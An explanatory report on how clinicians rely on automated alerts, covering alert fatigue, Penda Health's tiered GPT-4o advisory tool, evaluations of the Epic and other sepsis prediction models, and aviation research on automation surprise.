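The older range comes from Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They also tested two explanations for alert fatigue, which were overload, in which clinicians have too much information to sort through, and desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as it becomes familiar. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders a year, about things like vaccines and screening tests, and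 accepted 19% of them. Clinicians also typically received nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepted under 1%.

Acceptance of reminders fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. Both findings fit the overload explanation. But clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits were no less likely to accept reminders, and those who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more. Workload alone therefore doesn't explain the data, although annual totals are a poor measure of how rushed a clinician was when an alert appeared.

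Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians became desensitised to alerts. They could follow only six new reminders over time, and just one, for the flu vaccine, lost its effect after an early peak. By then, many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. However, they cite another study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

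A repeated reminder often concerns something the clinician has already decided, so fatigue may not be why clinicians override repeats. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. The study compared clinicians with one another without changing the reminders they received, so it can't show that removing some reminders would make clinicians accept the rest.

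### Why an override rate can't show whether reliance is calibrated

Imagine two clinicians who each receive the 1,150 alerts from the example. The first responds to all 180 true alerts and overrides the 970 false ones. The second responds to 180 alerts at random, of which about 28 are true. Both override 84% of their alerts, but the second dismisses true alerts for about 152 patients.

Overriding an alert doesn't always mean ignoring it either. In the Saudi hospital, the most common reasons physicians gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%) as recommended. Some may have picked any reason just to close the window, but others were probably following the advice while keeping the drug. Conversely, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians who dropped an order after an alert later entered the same order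 again, so the log counted them as having accepted advice they ultimately rejected.

Clinicians treat alerts differently when they have an obvious reason to. Going by the counts in the painkiller study, they accepted 96% of alerts for patients with no earlier record of such drugs, but 40% of those for patients with one. Many probably reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before could take it again.

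Useless alerts seem to affect how clinicians handle useful ones. Ancker and colleagues describe a study in which experts reviewed patients' charts to find mistaken overrides. The only factor associated with these mistakes was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time. This is more direct evidence of harm from alert fatigue than any override rate, because the experts judged whether each decision was right.

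### Fewer alerts and tiers of urgency

The simplest remedy is to remove alerts that serve no purpose. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about suicidal patients that appeared only after nurses had completed the suicide assessment. The alert also relied on old diagnoses, such as depression, instead of the reason for admission. In one hospital, removing irrelevant drug alerts lowered pharmacists' override rate, but only from 93% to 86%. Timing also matters. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart for some other purpose.

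Another option is to raise the threshold for an alert. According to *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (2026), this reduces false warnings but misses more real events. Suppose a higher threshold in the example reduced sensitivity to 40% but increased specificity to 98%. The system would then produce 120 true alerts and 194 false ones, a PPV of 38%. If clinicians matched their response rate to the PPV and chose alerts at random, they would respond to about 46 true alerts, compared with 28 before. A less sensitive system could therefore help more patients, but only if clinicians respond more often as alerts become more reliable. If clinicians already check every alert, the higher threshold would mean 60 more missed patients.

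Tiered systems avoid a single threshold by interrupting only for serious problems and showing lesser ones quietly. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that tiers have proved feasible only in single-site studies. The same is true of software that learns which alerts a prescriber tends to ignore and stops showing them. That software seems risky because it would hide true alerts from a prescriber who habitually ignores them.

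### Penda Health's safety net in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built one of the best-studied tiered systems. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o at several points in a visit. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell means there is advice the clinician can choose to open, and a red pop-up means there is a serious problem the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

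*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how much work it took to set the alert thresholds. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history set off too many red alerts, so Penda relaxed that rule. Acknowledging one red alert could also trigger another, until engineers fixed the fault. Penda first planned to show only red alerts but added yellow ones because many useful corrections were less urgent. According to Michigan Public (2026), one clinical officer credits the tool with helping her find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home.

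Penda gave the AI tool to a random half of its clinicians in 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated a sample of the notes without knowing who had used the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Pairs of physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

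The alerts alone had little effect. Early in the rollout, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as colleagues whose alerts the software recorded but never displayed. Penda then made the software faster, coached its staff and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other group. Clinicians also began to avoid the mistakes that triggered red alerts. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which is still high for a system meant to interrupt only for serious problems.

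The colours did carry information, as the share of visits with an error shows:

| Final colour | History | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33% | 29% | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 23% | 33% | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 15% | 31% | 21% | 34% |

The colour made no real difference for tests. A third of the treatments that received a green tick contained an error. The physicians found no meaningful error in more than half of the diagnoses left in red, so ranking clinicians by their number of unresolved red alerts could push some of them to change a correct diagnosis.

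*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of whether AI improved patients' outcomes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a modest benefit. Expert reviewers found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes.

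The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered only 28% of the clinicians' decisions justified. Clinicians followed none of the advice in 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 decisions judged unjustified came from clinicians who had followed some or all of it.

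False alarms can't explain most of this under-reliance, because the advice was usually sound. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by the time an alert arrived, and found it awkward to take it back. Others wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda therefore coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, so that they would see an alert before acting on the decision.

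## What happened when hospitals deployed sepsis prediction models?

Hospitals that deployed sepsis prediction models generally got many false alerts, and deaths also fell at a few of them. The most widely used model in the United States did no better than chance at detecting sepsis that clinicians didn't already suspect. Its successor is much better, but most of the patients it flags still don't develop sepsis. The strongest evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes from a randomised trial of an alert that used no machine learning.

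### Why an early warning could help

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It affects nearly 49 million people a year and kills about 11 million (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*). The main treatments, antibiotics and intravenous fluids, work better the sooner they start. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. If that increase is relative, a 10% risk of dying would rise to about 10.4% after one hour's delay and over 12% after six.

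Early sepsis is hard to recognise because fever, a fast pulse and confusion have many other causes. Software that checks every patient's record every 15 minutes might flag a worrying combination of these signs before a busy doctor notices it. But false alerts do harm, since they take staff away from other patients and can lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

No single test shows when sepsis began, so researchers label cases afterwards from patient records. They typically look for signs of organ damage around the time a clinician ordered antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for microbes in blood or another fluid). The labels used to judge a model therefore depend partly on what clinicians did.

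### The first Epic Sepsis Model

More than half of US hospitals keep their records in software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that gave each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updated it several times an hour. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their medical centre. The AUROC was 0.63. The model triggered alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). It correctly flagged the other 843, which gives a PPV of 12%. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

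Much of the gap between the two AUROC figures probably comes from how each side defined a case. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic developed the model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated onset from when a clinician intervened. Billing practices vary between hospitals, and clinicians miss some cases. Epic had therefore trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis rather than to predict sepsis itself.

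*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how much a model's scores reflected clinicians' existing suspicion of sepsis. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a culture, antibiotics, fluids or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Those orders go into the record, and the model used antibiotics as an input, so it could flag a patient because a doctor had already acted on that suspicion. The researchers measured the model's accuracy on 77,582 hospitalisations, first with all its predictions and then with only the earlier ones.

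| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any order that suggested suspicion of sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model is no better than guessing. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the formal criteria.

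When Kamran and colleagues counted every prediction up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was still only 0.55. That count included predictions made between a lactate test and treatment, when an alert might still save time because the doctor may not have made up her mind.

The drop may also have occurred because the model had less data early in the stay. The median record held 22 orders at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. When they excluded the later predictions, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. This suggests that early prediction is hard in general, and that echoing clinicians' suspicion probably explains only part of the drop in Epic's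 model. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, the computer scientist Jenna Wiens suggests that this suspicion may have got into the model's data unintentionally.

Echoing makes calibrated reliance harder. A doctor who half suspects sepsis orders a culture, sees a high score and takes it as a second opinion, though the score partly reflects her own suspicion. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made a similar mistake when they treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own. The score is also least informative for patients nobody suspects of having sepsis, who would benefit most from a warning.

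The first model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals covering more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of distinguishing sepsis from a very sick patient's other problems. They suggested that such models may be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less severely ill, though sepsis is also less common there.

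### Version 2

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 were still using the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, each of which had tuned it. To compare false alerts fairly, they chose the score cutoff that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

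| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. Version 2 also seems to rely less on signs that clinicians already suspect sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. In the cases version 2 caught, its warning came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site.

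Even so, 74% to 87% of the patients that version 2 flagged did not have sepsis. As with the alerts in the previous section, this is largely because sepsis is rare.

The thresholds show that the same score means different things in different hospitals. A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three sites. Some of the difference probably comes from the tuning, which in effect gave each site its own model. A nurse who moves from Michigan to Emory can't interpret scores the way she did before, and a hospital that copies another's threshold may miss many cases or flag far too many patients. The score also isn't a probability, as Dutta and colleagues point out, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

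The accuracy figures also leave out some of the earliest cases. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. Clinicians can't infer anything about such patients from the absence of an alert.

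### One model, three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues ran a tuned version 2 on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, without showing the scores to clinicians. They judged the model against three common definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
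| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A vendor could therefore honestly report 0.94 and a critic 0.85 for the same model on the same patients. The definition also affects what clinicians can learn from experience, because the same alert may count as correct under one definition and false under another.

At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity for Sepsis-3, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all encounters, and 11% of the flagged encounters were sepsis cases. Even when the threshold was set so high that the model flagged few patients, no more than half of those flagged had sepsis.

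Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test and concluded that version 2 does not depend on clinicians' suspicion. Under Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event definition, the model was no less accurate when they kept only predictions made before the first order for cultures or antibiotics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both definitions use those same orders to date the onset of sepsis, so the main analysis had probably already excluded most of the later predictions. Under SEP-1, which dates the onset from vital signs and organ damage, accuracy fell slightly.

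When the researchers kept only predictions from before the first lactate test, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues saw almost no such drop for lactate, and it isn't clear why the two results differ. Version 2 probably reflects clinicians' existing suspicion of sepsis much less than version 1 does, but how much less is uncertain.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

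The model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, so one patient can have hundreds. Researchers can assess its accuracy once per patient, using a single score for each, or assess every prediction separately. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did both. They ran version 2 silently, without tuning it, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals, 1,049 of them with sepsis. They used Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25.

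| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | About 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

The per-patient figures use the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay if the patient never developed it. The per-prediction figures use one score for each hour of the stay, starting two hours after admission. That score is the patient's highest from the past two hours, and it is checked against whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.

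PPV can be much lower when calculated per hourly prediction than per patient. Suppose patient A's score is above the threshold for the first four hours of her stay and again for the five hours before sepsis begins on the third day. Patient B's score is above it for 20 hours, and he never develops sepsis. One of the two flagged patients had sepsis, so the PPV per patient is 50%. If each hour above the threshold counts as a separate prediction, only the five just before onset are right and 24 are wrong, so the PPV is 17%.

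Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's performance. It ignores false alerts early in the stay of someone who develops sepsis later, like those in the first four hours of patient A's stay. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off a false alert, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. And researchers can pick out the eight hours before sepsis only because they know when it began, but during those hours nobody on the ward knows when it will begin.

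The hour-by-hour method is also a harder test of the model, but it seems fair. By the second day, most patients who were obviously not septic have gone home, so the model has to rank patients who are all fairly ill.

The per-prediction figures are closer to what clinicians experience, because a nurse who sees an alert has to decide whether the patient is about to get worse. But hospital software doesn't usually repeat an alert every 15 minutes, so the number of false alerts per true one depends on how the hospital sets up the alerts. The per-patient figures suit decisions that staff make once in a stay, such as putting someone on a watchlist. Wong and colleagues' results differ in the same way. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours, but only four to eight if sepsis at any later point in the stay counted.

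Tuttle and colleagues' AUROC of 0.62 is probably too low for a hospital that has tuned the model. Wong and colleagues found a per-prediction AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight. The low PPV is a more consistent finding. It was between 2% and 5% at all four of Wong and colleagues' sites for predictions 4 or 12 hours ahead.

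### Which patients the model gets wrong

Version 2 has uneven competence by age, as Tuttle and colleagues' per-patient results show.

| Age | Sepsis cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 99% | 23% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 91% | 16% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 68% | 14% | 0.75 |

The model has a higher AUROC for young patients than for old ones, but at a threshold of 25 it misses 65% of sepsis cases in people under 34, because their scores rarely get that high. In people over 69, it catches two thirds of the cases but also flags about a third of the patients who don't have sepsis. By these figures, patients over 69 accounted for a quarter of all hospitalisations but about 60% of those the model flagged.

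A clinician who knew this would treat the two groups differently. An alert about a 25-year-old deserves more attention than one about an 80-year-old. The absence of an alert shouldn't reassure anyone who sees signs of sepsis in the 25-year-old, even though 99.5% of the young patients without an alert were indeed free of it. A hospital could also set a lower threshold for young patients, since the model ranks them well and a lower score would catch more cases. That wouldn't solve the problem in older patients, where the ranking itself is worse. (With only 54 cases under 34, the exact figures for that group are uncertain.)

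The model's accuracy also depends on where the patient is. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC per prediction of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They think this is because patients in intensive care are all at high risk and already have abnormal readings, which makes them harder to tell apart.

The overall AUROC of 0.89 in that study was high largely because 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and those patients were easy to classify. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Ward doctors see only admitted patients, so the lower figure better reflects how well the tool works on their patients.

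Performance varied much less by sex and race. Tuttle and colleagues found similar performance across sexes and races, and Wong and colleagues found no major differences beyond those they would expect from how common sepsis was in each group.

### What happens when hospitals mute alerts

Many hospitals mute further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues recommend this. In their simulation, an eight-hour mute substantially reduced the number of alerts, but the remaining alerts were no more accurate.

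When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after every alert, the AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alert early in their stay, and the mute then hides later alerts that would have been right. For example, an alert might appear at 8 a.m. for a patient who looks fine, and the nurse reasonably dismisses it. If the patient starts to deteriorate at noon and has sepsis by 5 p.m., the mute will have hidden every warning until 4 p.m.

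The simulation probably overstates the harm because it assumes the staff know nothing about a patient whose alerts are muted. In practice, the first alert may have led someone to watch the patient or start treatment. How long to mute alerts should depend on what the clinician did. Another alert adds little once a nurse has called a doctor, but if the nurse dismissed the first alert, a sharp rise in the score is new information, and a hospital could let it override the mute.

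### Systems linked to better outcomes

A model's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether it helps patients, and even an inaccurate one sometimes can. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, an editorial on one of the systems below, notes that few medical AI models have been tested in randomised trials and even fewer have shown a meaningful benefit in them. The main results on sepsis alerts come from studies with quite different designs.

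| System | Design | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Cohort, not randomised | Clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, or did not | Mortality 3.3 points lower with confirmation |
| COMPOSER | Before and after, not randomised | Actual mortality against a forecast | Mortality 1.9 points lower than forecast |
| Epic model, one centre | Small randomised study | Care with or without the alert | More days alive and out of hospital |
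| SCREEN | Wards randomised | Visible or hidden alerts | Mortality 15% lower in relative terms |

#### TREWS

TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals. The outcome study covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours.

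Clinicians responded much more strongly to these alerts than to the drug alerts in the previous section. In a related analysis covering two years, they evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated.

But every patient in the outcome study had an alert, so the study compares prompt responses with slow or absent ones and can't show what would have happened without TREWS. Clinicians were also more likely to dismiss alerts about complex cases and patients with unusual symptoms. These patients may do worse no matter how quickly clinicians respond, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for that. Boussina and colleagues call the results compelling but note that the study was not randomised.

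#### COMPOSER

COMPOSER is a neural network that the University of California San Diego introduced in two emergency departments in December 2022. Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 sepsis patients from before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. In-hospital mortality was 9.5% after the launch, compared with a forecast of 11.4% without COMPOSER, or 22 fewer deaths than expected.

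More than half of this effect comes from a statistical model's forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. Actual mortality fell by 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%, and the forecast rise accounts for the other 1.1 points. The forecast may well be right, since the five months included a winter, when sepsis is deadlier. The fall in mortality was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

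Before-and-after studies of sepsis have another weakness, which Dutta and colleagues noted in an earlier study of Epic's model. When staff pay more attention to sepsis, they may diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no lives are saved. In San Diego, the number of sepsis cases rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day after the launch. But lactate levels and organ damage at the onset of sepsis were about the same in both periods, so milder cases are unlikely to fully explain the lower death rate there.

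The way San Diego introduced COMPOSER probably mattered as much as the model. The team spent about six months preparing, surveyed the nurses, and had physicians review the alerts before anyone on the wards saw them. Alerts went to nurses because they open patients' charts more often than doctors do. The system sent no alert if staff had already begun the standard sepsis treatment. It also muted further alerts for 8 hours after a nurse answered that she suspected no infection, and for 12 hours after she said she would call a doctor or treatment was under way.

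Each nurse received an average of 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately for about 55% of alerts, and they closed 6% without answering. These rates stayed steady for all five months, with no sign of alert fatigue. If about 20% of alerts were correct, as in earlier testing, at least 64% of the alerts nurses said they would escalate immediately were for patients without sepsis. When alerts are that rare, a department can check nearly every flagged patient, so its nurses don't need to be good at guessing which alerts are correct.

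Patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse said she would call a doctor. This is consistent with the alerts working by prompting nurses to call doctors, but nurses presumably called about the patients who looked sickest, and doctors would have treated those patients faster anyway. The study also didn't include patients without sepsis, so it doesn't show how many of them received unnecessary antibiotics.

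#### COMPOSER's "indeterminate" cases

If a patient is too unlike the stored examples from its training data, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" instead of giving a score. It does this using conformal prediction, which a later section explains. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) tested this on data from 515,720 patients. The model labeled as indeterminate about 20% of the time periods for patients without sepsis and 8% of those for patients with it.

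Shashikumar and colleagues report that the method cut false alarms by 77% to 85% compared with simpler models. Yet at the outside hospital where they tested it, the PPV barely improved, from 23.0% to 24.3% in intensive care and from 13.0% to 13.4% in the emergency department. If the model caught the same number of cases, a drop that large in false alarms should have raised the PPV far more. The two measures may count alarms differently, but the small gain in PPV is a reason to be cautious about the reported drop.

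Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how a clinician should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. In San Diego, the nurses' alert appeared only for scores above the threshold, so an indeterminate patient presumably looked the same to them as a low-risk one. The label would then reduce false alerts without helping nurses notice which patients need their own judgment. Few patients with sepsis were indeterminate throughout (a median of 1.1% across the test groups), so the label would seldom hide a case completely.

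The San Diego group later added a large language model to COMPOSER. When COMPOSER's score is uncertain, the language model checks the clinical notes for signs of other conditions that resemble sepsis before the system decides whether to send an alert. In a test on 2,500 patient encounters, the combined system detected 72% of sepsis cases with a PPV of 53%. A chart review found that 62% of the false positives had a bacterial infection, so many of the false alerts still concerned patients who needed treatment.

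#### The randomised trials

Boussina and colleagues describe two small randomised studies. One used a machine-learning alert for half of 142 patients on wards and in intensive care, and found lower mortality and shorter stays in that half. The other is the single-centre study of Epic's model in the table. The better outcomes in that study are surprising given the Michigan results, and nobody has replicated them elsewhere. Pharmacists received the alerts as well as clinicians, which may have helped patients get antibiotics faster however good the scores were.

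The SCREEN trial was much larger, with about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. Every ward began with hidden alerts, and the researchers randomised the order in which wards switched to visible ones. The alert used a simple rule that required at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. After adjustment, visible alerts produced a 15% relative reduction in deaths in hospital within 90 days. Clinicians who saw the alerts ordered more lactate tests and were about twice as likely to order intravenous fluids.

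This is better evidence than the TREWS or COMPOSER studies provide, because the wards that switched early differed from the others only by chance. It also suggests that a sepsis alert can save lives by getting clinicians to reassess a patient, even if the rule behind it is crude. But patients on the wards with visible alerts had more *C. difficile* infections, which are gut infections that often follow antibiotic use, so the extra attention may have led to some overtreatment. The mortality result shows that the benefits of responding outweighed the harms on average, but not whether clinicians acted on the right alerts.

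## What does research on automation surprise explain?

Research on automation surprise explains how skilled people can misunderstand a machine they use every day. They learn how it behaves in routine work, but its displays show little of what it is doing, and they seldom face situations that would expose their misunderstandings. Much of this applies to clinical AI. The biggest difference is that a pilot usually discovers the problem when the aircraft does something odd, whereas a doctor who follows a wrong AI answer may see nothing odd.

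### How cockpit automation surprises pilots

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its user did not expect and cannot immediately explain. The best-known research concerns airliners, and Sarter, Woods and Billings wrote a 1997 handbook chapter on the subject, *Automation surprises*. Pilots of modern airliners spend much of a flight supervising a flight management system, a computer that steers the aircraft along a route they have entered. The system has many modes, settings that determine what it controls and how. Pilots can use at least five methods just to change altitude.

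*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) concludes that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction from the crew, the crew's understanding of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next, all at the same time. Pilots then ask questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

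In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) collected pilots' accounts of such events. In one, air traffic control had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. They complied but didn't change the cruise altitude stored in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started its descent, and by the time the crew worked out why, their airspeed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. They then started the descent themselves. To get back to the planned path, the computer brought the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute, which triggered an air traffic control alert and raised the airspeed to its limit.

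That crew learned of the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from a display, which Woods and Sarter say is typical. Learning this way can leave little time to recover.

Surprises were common even among experienced crews. In an earlier survey that Sarter and Woods cite, about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the Boeing 757 agreed that its automation still surprised them. Sarter and Woods got broadly similar answers from 135 pilots of the Boeing 737-300. But only 15% of the pilots they contacted replied, and pilots who had experienced surprises may have been more likely to reply.

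### Mode errors and the Bangalore crash

A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the active mode. Typing a password with caps lock on is a harmless example. In one airliner, pilots entered either a vertical speed or an angle of descent on the same display, depending on the mode, and a descent of 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as one of 2.5 degrees.

*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces such problems to difficulty identifying the current mode, understanding what the automation does in it, and predicting what will happen next. All three difficulties seem to have contributed to the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore, which Sarter and Woods reconstruct roughly as follows.

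1. The aircraft came within 200 feet of an altitude that the pilot had entered earlier. This automatically put the system into a phase called "altitude acquisition".
2. The pilot selected a lower altitude. During altitude acquisition, that selection also activates a mode called "open descent", which pilots can otherwise turn on by pulling a knob.
3. In open descent, the engines go to idle and the automation controls speed by adjusting the aircraft's pitch. Without engine power, the aircraft could hold the selected speed only by descending very steeply. Altitude limits that the crew had programmed had no effect in this mode.
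4. The mode label on the display changed, but the pilot, who had no reason to expect a change, apparently didn't notice.
5. The crew realised what had happened ten seconds before impact. With the engines at idle, they could not recover, and the aircraft hit the ground short of the runway.

Sarter and Woods inferred what the pilot knew and expected. But the rule behind the mode change was real, and it shows how an ordinary action can have a very different effect because of something the automation did moments earlier.

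### Gaps that only unusual situations reveal

Sarter and Woods also tested 20 airline pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft type for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route, but the pilots did much worse in unusual situations.

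Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how to abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the power back up if a pilot only pulls the levers back, so the pilot has to disconnect it first. Only four of the 20 immediately mentioned disconnecting it, and one of those thought it was just standard procedure. Because the pilots described the procedure without carrying it out, the result may exaggerate the danger. Some pilots argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand, though Sarter and Woods doubt that pilots who didn't understand the throttle would have known to do so.

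The researchers also asked the pilots how to leave the automatic approach mode late in the descent, as a crew might have to do to avoid a collision. Seven pilots knew no way to do it, and another seven suggested at least one method that would not have worked. Later, the simulator cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. People are poor at noticing that something has disappeared, and some pilots took several minutes to notice that the signal's indicators had vanished from the display, even though they were looking straight at it.

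Experienced pilots clearly outperformed the trainees on only three tasks. Routine flying had given them little reason to discover their misunderstandings, and they could avoid confusing parts of the system by sticking to a few familiar modes. "I never knew that I did not know this," one pilot said afterwards. Some pilots knew the throttle rule when questioned later but hadn't thought to apply it, so teaching people facts about a system may not be enough.

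### Why people miss the failures of steady automation

People may also fail to notice that automation has stopped working. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe what appears to be the first of the 1993 paper's two experiments, with 24 people.

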